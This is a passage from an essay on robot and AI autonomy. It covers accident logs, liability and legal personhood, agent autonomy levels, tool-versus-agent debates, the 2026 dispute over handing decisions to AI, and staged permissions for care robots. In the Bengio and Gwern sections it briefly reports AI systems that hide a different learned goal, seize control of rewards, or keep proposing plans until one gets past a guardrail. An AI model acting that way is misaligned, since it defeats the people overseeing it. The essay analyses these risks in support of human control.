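| Ruth's son told the robot to skip the check | The instruction, its time and who gave it | The son, and the maker for allowing it |
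| A remote operator ran the bath | A log of when a person took control | The company that employed the operator |
| The plumber set the boiler far too hot | Water temperatures over several weeks | The plumber, and perhaps the maker |

Perlo and colleagues recommend a "black box" that records a robot's sensor input, and its reasoning if possible, in the minutes before an accident. The recording would show that Ruth's robot didn't check the temperature, but not why, because the robot learned to rely on the tap months earlier. The robot should therefore also keep a compact history of what it has learned and which software it was running.

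An expert with the same network, images and instruction could rerun the robot's decision, then change one thing at a time, for example by adding a temperature reading. The log should also include the random numbers that many robots start from when computing each movement, because without them the rerun might not match the original.

EU law already requires some records. Perlo and colleagues report that the Machinery Regulation requires companies to keep data about safety-related decisions for a year, while the AI Act sets a minimum of six months for high-risk systems. They call this contradictory, but a company can comply with both by keeping the data for a year. A bigger problem is that the records may be incomplete, because the Machinery Regulation's rule concerns safety functions and may not cover the network that turned the tap. The AI Act won't solve this soon, because its rules for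 AI in regulated products have been legally delayed until August 2028, according to Liu.

A court also needs access to the records. In August 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that Tesla had said it didn't have key data from the Benavides crash, and that a hacker working for the plaintiffs had then recovered the data from the car's computer. Few victims could afford such help. A robot could send a sealed copy of its log to an independent body after any serious accident, so that neither the maker nor the owner could lose it. But a bathing robot's log may contain video of Ruth undressed, and every extra copy increases the risk of theft. The robot could store temperatures and commands for a year, but delete the video within hours unless there had been an accident.

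### Could the robot be liable itself?

A company is a legal person, so it can own money, sign contracts and be sued. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a similar status for the most sophisticated robots, as "electronic persons" that would have to compensate for any damage they caused. More than 150 experts opposed the idea in an open letter in 2018, and in 2020 the Parliament itself concluded that AI systems didn't need legal personality. In 2024 Utah passed a law that forbids its courts and agencies from recognising AI as a legal person.

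The main objection is that this status would protect manufacturers. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant set it out in *Of, For, and By the People* (2017). Suppose the law made Ruth's robot a person, and its maker gave it a fund of $50,000. If Ruth sued the robot and won $300,000, she could collect only the $50,000, and the maker would not have to pay the rest.

Supporters could reply that the law should require every robot to carry enough insurance. This would solve Ruth's problem, but it would work just as well if the maker or the owner held the policy, as car owners do now. Singh cites a European Parliament analysis that recommends compulsory insurance together with strict liability for operators. A fund or a policy can pay for accidents that are nobody's fault without making the robot a legal person.

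Some philosophers think a machine could deserve blame, so the question isn't only about money. Danaher describes Christian List's proposal to treat some AI systems like companies and other groups, which people already hold collectively responsible. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* points out that writers in this debate mean different things by responsibility. Sparrow asks whether a machine can deserve punishment, while others ask whether someone has to explain and justify what happened. A robot might one day give Ruth a good explanation without being able to suffer for what it did. But blaming the robot doesn't reduce the maker's blame. Even if the robot deserved blame for trusting the tap, the company would still have sold it without a thermometer.

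## Should developers build machines with this much autonomy?

If people are responsible for the harm their machines do, they also have to decide which machines to build. Few people in this debate object to a robot that chooses how to grip a plate, and few want a powerful machine that sets its own final goals. They disagree mainly about the steps in between, especially those that nobody can undo.

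### Does risk grow with autonomy?

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face (2025) argue that the more control people give up to an agent, the more risks they face. They sort programs into five levels by how much a language model controls. At the first level, the program only displays the model's answer. At the second, the model picks one of the paths that programmers wrote. At the third, it chooses which function to run and with what inputs, and at the fourth, it also chooses how many functions to run and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes new code and runs it.

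The last step, letting an agent write and run its own code, matters most. Developers can keep an agent from emailing strangers by not giving it an email function, but an agent with this ability could make one.

Mitchell and colleagues examine how autonomy affects 14 values, including privacy, efficiency and safety. They accept that more autonomous agents can be more helpful and save more time, but they expect the risks to privacy, safety and security to grow too. They find no clear benefit from full autonomy. They base this expectation about risk on earlier research, product marketing and case studies, not on measured accident rates.

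In 1980, computers wrongly reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared warning systems and discovered that the alarm was false. The incident is a strong argument for a human check when people have minutes to make it and a mistake would be irreversible. It is less relevant to a robot that has half a second to move its arm away from a child.

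Giving up control sometimes reduces risk. A safety-rated stop takes a decision away from a person who would react too slowly. Mitchell and colleagues could reply that engineers fixed the rule for that stop in advance, so it involves little autonomy in their sense. That reply doesn't cover a driverless taxi that swerves around a cyclist, because the taxi has to choose its own path without waiting for approval.

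Mitchell and colleagues' definition of full autonomy is also hard to apply. Coding agents write and run new code, and if that makes them fully autonomous, then full autonomy has an obvious benefit. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Anthropic said Claude wrote over 90% of the company's codebase in September. But the definition also specifies running code "beyond predefined constraints", and a coding agent on a sealed computer still has constraints. Their argument is strongest as a case for limits that the agent can't rewrite. For example, a disconnected network cable blocks network access even if the agent mistakes a real system for a simulation.

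### An AI that explains but doesn't act

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) worry about agents far more capable than people. Such an agent might behave as intended in every test but later turn out to have learned a different goal, or it might seize control of whatever gives it rewards. They don't claim to know how likely this is, but because the harm could include human extinction, they argue that developers should take precautions without waiting to find out.

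Some researchers have proposed a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals in the world. One part would generate theories that could explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It would try to explain what people write rather than imitate it. If a brochure calls a robot safe, the Scientist AI would consider both that the robot may be safe and that the writer may be trying to sell it.

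A prediction can still affect what happens. A forecast that a candidate will lose might keep her supporters at home and cause her to lose. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system what would happen if its predictions had no effect.

A Scientist AI could help researchers directly, or it could check an agent's plans. Before a robot took an action $a$, the system would estimate the probability of harm, and a guardrail would allow the action only if

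$$\Pr(\text{harm} \mid a) < \tau$$

People would choose the limit $\tau$. If they set it at 1 in 10,000 and the system estimated a 1 in 500 chance that a patient would fall, the robot would have to leave her in bed.

One objection is that a system that only explains can't do tasks such as making beds, so a person or another machine still has to act. A guardrail that checks those actions is only as reliable as its estimates of harm. Suppose it wrongly approves one harmful plan in a hundred. An agent that keeps proposing new plans until one passes may well end up with a harmful plan that the guardrail misjudged. Bengio and colleagues want the system to report its uncertainty accurately, which should help, but their paper sets out a research plan and doesn't test a finished system.

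Their argument also applies much less to a robot that folds towels, because such a robot doesn't threaten humanity. For agents that people do build, they suggest narrow knowledge, a limited range of actions and short planning horizons, all of which a sensibly designed kitchen robot could have.

### Should robots stay tools?

In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson (2010) objects to treating robots as persons. Bryson later said in Imaginary Worlds' *The Robot Uprising* that the title was a mistake, because people took it to mean that robots could be human and that owners should treat them badly. Bryson meant that robots should be "servants you own", with goals that come from people.

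On this view, people remain responsible for what a robot does because they decided to build it. Bryson says builders have a duty to keep it that way. They should back up a robot's memory and mass-produce its body, so that nobody in a burning building hesitates between saving the robot and saving a person. They should also avoid making it look human if they can.

Prescott replies in *Robots are not just tools* that a robot could be both a tool and a companion, and that insisting on one category hides interesting questions about the other. Bryson partly agrees, accepting that some isolated people might benefit from a bond with a robot. But a robot doesn't need to choose its own goals to be good company.

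A more serious objection is that developers may not be able to determine what their machines pursue. *Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that engineers can't make an AI docile just by wanting it to be, because training it to be more effective also tends to make it more driven. If that is right, Bryson was wrong to say that we determine robots' goals. Her advice would still stand, because a company that can't determine its robot's goals has good reason not to sell it as a servant.

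### When people are slow, absent or tired

Human control can also lead to more deaths. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that supporters of handing decisions to AI often cite driverless cars. They argue that people should drive far less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. If human drivers killed 100 people a year in a city and driverless cars would kill 40, a mayor who banned the cars would be responsible for a policy that caused 60 more deaths a year.

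The averages leave out the risk that a bad software update could make thousands of cars fail on the same morning, whereas a tired driver endangers one street. That risk is a good reason to introduce updates gradually, but it doesn't justify keeping tired drivers on the road.

Another common argument for autonomy is that robots can do dangerous work. Mitchell and colleagues themselves accept that robots could save lives by defusing bombs, removing poisons or working in hazardous factories. But a person who steers a bomb-disposal robot from a distance is also safe from the blast. The robot needs to make its own decisions only if the radio link is too slow or might fail, as on Mars. Robots also don't necessarily make a workplace safer for the people who stay there. Perlo and colleagues cite several reports that industrial injuries increased after AI-controlled robots arrived.

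Staff shortages are a better argument for autonomy, because every remote operator is one more person to hire. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, imagine a care home in 2036 where robots fetch the coffee and change the sheets. Exhausted employees once ran up and down the corridors with bedpans, but the carers now have time to talk to residents.

A real home might instead use the robots to employ fewer carers. Bryson gives the example of an unstaffed railway station, where the ticket machines usually work well, but when a train misses its stop at six on a Sunday morning, nobody is there to apologise or arrange a taxi to the airport. The benefit of autonomy in a care home therefore depends partly on how the owners use the time it saves.

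### Will agents replace tools?

People could avoid much of the risk if an AI that only advises were nearly as useful as one that acts. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), a critique of a charity concerned with AI risk, argued that an advisory AI, or "tool", could be extraordinarily useful. Tools and agents both calculate which action would best achieve some result, but a tool explains its answer to a person, while an agent carries out the action. Google Maps, for example, scores several routes and displays the best, which the driver can ignore. Karnofsky thought such a tool would have no reason to trick anyone. Since programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action, he expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default.

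Four years later, the essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argued that agents would outcompete tools. One reason is that people slow machines down. If human review takes a share $h$ of the time a job needs, and the machine's part becomes $s$ times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

Suppose an agent takes 30 minutes to do a task and a reviewer then takes 30 minutes to check it. If the agent becomes ten times faster, the whole job still takes 33 minutes, only about 1.8 times faster than before. Even an instant agent would only double the speed. The faster the agent gets, the greater the speedup its owner gets from removing the reviewer.

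Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools. An AI that chooses which data to examine, which experiments to run and how long to think can learn more than one that receives a fixed set of data. An agent can always limit itself to giving advice, so in principle it should do at least as well as a tool, provided it has learned when not to act. This argument is about performance on the task, and an agent that performs better could still be more dangerous.

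Later systems partly support both writers' views. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* revisited the disagreement in 2023, when chatbots mostly answered questions and left people to act on the answers. These models had learned much by predicting text, without acting in the world, which favours Karnofsky's view. Developers then connected the models to computers and gave them tasks, and users wanted these agents. Human review also began to disappear, as Gwern predicted. Experienced users of Claude Code let it approve its own actions more often than beginners did, and Anthropic later made an automatic classifier the default in place of manual approval.

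But Karnofsky was right that calculation and action can stay separate, as in the "tool mode" he described. A developer could easily add a request for approval between DeepMind's robot planner and the software that carries out its commands. Claude Code can already show a plan before it starts, and users reject many of those plans, but people often switch tool mode off.

Gwern predicts what people will buy, but that doesn't settle what developers should sell, since harmful products such as cigarettes can also sell very well. Gwern also accepts that laws and fear of rare disasters can slow the spread of agents. But if the prediction is right, one cautious company can't achieve much by refusing to build them, because customers will go elsewhere, so any effective limit has to apply to its competitors too.

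### The dispute of November 2026

In late 2026, AI executives argued publicly about handing over decisions far larger than a household robot's. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, criticised what he called a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. He told a Harvard audience that this was a consensus only "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they thought it was good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). An essay based on the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), appeared on OpenAI's website as his personal view. A week earlier, *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quoted an employee of a large AI lab who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity but said, "It's not my preferred outcome."

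On 25 November, Mills reported in Axios that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. The report relied on unnamed sources but also quoted public remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions.

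Mills set these remarks beside statements from rival companies. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." A spokesperson for Anthropic replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trained Claude not to undermine human oversight.

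Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up self-determination or legitimate government. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had a "mixed" view of letting it complete tasks. His examples were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying that more autonomy in such work is "clearly desirable in many cases". He also said that AI that builds more powerful AI might need limits.

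Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they repeated slogans about human control without changing their products. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him about the slogans. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei's reply did not address his earlier remarks.

Anthropic's CEO and Altman have stated very similar positions. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Altman had also called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea" that month. Both their companies sell agents that do more and more work without people.

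Some critics think the shared position is insincere or empty. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argues that Amodei's writing, and more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic, reasonably suggest support for a handover. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) objects that nobody voted for companies to build machines that replace people. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks most AI companies reject a handover but have no better plan, and knows of no sound alternative except not building superintelligence. Promising to keep people in charge doesn't answer these objections. A company would have to explain how people could control a system that understands far more than they do.

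### Handing over a task or a government

A good way to tell whether a decision is a task or an act of government is to ask who chooses the goal and whether the people affected can change it. The decision's importance doesn't settle the question. A passenger in a driverless taxi chooses the destination and can take the bus tomorrow. When the taxi brakes for a child, it makes a life-or-death decision, but nearly everyone agrees on the goal.

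Deciding which patient gets the last intensive-care bed is also life-critical, but people disagree about whether the goal is to favour the sickest patient, the one with the most years left to live, or the one who arrived first. If a hospital lets an AI settle that question, the AI is exercising power over patients who never agreed to its priorities, even if a manager calls it a scheduling task. Amodei's remark about life-critical cases could refer to either kind of decision. This ambiguity may explain some of the argument, since his examples are mostly tasks, while his critics fear AI governing people.

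Separating a robot's movements, steps and goals shows that the writers agree more than their titles suggest. Bryson wants people to choose a robot's goals, and so do Mitchell and colleagues. Neither rules out a robot that folds towels in whatever way works best. When Bryson calls such a robot a tool and its manufacturer calls it autonomous, they may be describing the same machine. They would disagree about a companion robot whose makers want it to have its own desires, because that concerns its goals.

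Karnofsky would have a person approve an agent's steps until experience shows that a particular review is unnecessary, while Mitchell and colleagues would let the agent choose steps within fixed limits. Gwern expects competition to gradually remove such limits. A company that has a person approve every step will usually be slower than a competitor that drops the approvals, so a company's promises about control mean little unless it says which steps a person still approves.

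People can also give up their choice of goals gradually, by handing over the steps toward them. Suppose a city council asks an AI to prepare its budget. At first the councillors change a lot of it, but after ten years they no longer understand it well enough to propose an alternative. They still vote, and officially the AI has only completed a task, but its assumptions now determine whether the city builds a library or repairs a bridge. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's similar fear that "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore". To keep control, the councillors would need to remain able to write a different budget, and perhaps actually write one every few years.

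### When could a care robot lift a patient alone?

People can choose something between permanent supervision and full autonomy. They can restrict a robot to certain tasks and places, give it more freedom where mistakes are reversible, and widen its permissions as evidence comes in. In 2012, Karnofsky proposed something similar for data collection by AI tools. Perlo and colleagues recommend mandatory testing and certification for robots.

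In a care home, a robot could soon restock cupboards alone, because mistakes such as a misplaced towel are easy to fix. But a resident who falls while being lifted can break a hip, so the first permission to lift residents unsupervised should be narrow. It might cover moving residents who weigh less than 90 kilograms, can sit up and have agreed to it from one type of bed to a wheelchair, with a carer nearby.

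Suppose carers seriously injure a resident in one of every 10,000 such lifts. (The figure is invented, and a real home would need to measure its own rate.) If the robot's injury rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ lifts without a serious injury is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when

$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The robot would therefore need about 30,000 lifts without a serious injury before evaluators could be 95% confident that it was at least as safe as the carers. If one resident were seriously injured, the robot would need about 47,000 lifts in total. A home that makes 40 lifts a day would take two years to reach 30,000, but 20 similar homes could together reach that number in 38 days if they used the same robot in the same way.

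A carer would stand beside the robot during these lifts and catch anyone who slipped, so counting only injuries would make the robot look safer than it is. Evaluators should count every intervention as an injury unless the recording clearly shows that the resident was in no danger. They should also use weighted dummies to stage rare emergencies, such as a power cut halfway through a lift or a resident who faints or grabs the bed rail. In each case the robot would have to lower the dummy safely, and separate safety-rated equipment would have to limit the robot's force.

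The carer could then move to the doorway and later down the corridor. If the robot can safely hold a resident for two minutes after something goes wrong, help must reliably arrive in less than two minutes, even during the busiest hour of the night. The permission should lapse after a serious injury until investigators know the cause. It should also lapse when the developer installs a new model, because 30,000 good lifts by the old model are weak evidence about the new one.

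The right comparison also depends on who, if anyone, would otherwise do the lifting. A short-staffed home may leave residents waiting at night. If one in ten of them tries to get up alone, and one in a hundred of those is seriously hurt, waiting injures one resident in 1,000. A robot that injured one in 5,000 would be twice as dangerous as the carers but five times safer than waiting. The home could reasonably use the robot on nights when no carer was available, as long as it kept trying to hire one.
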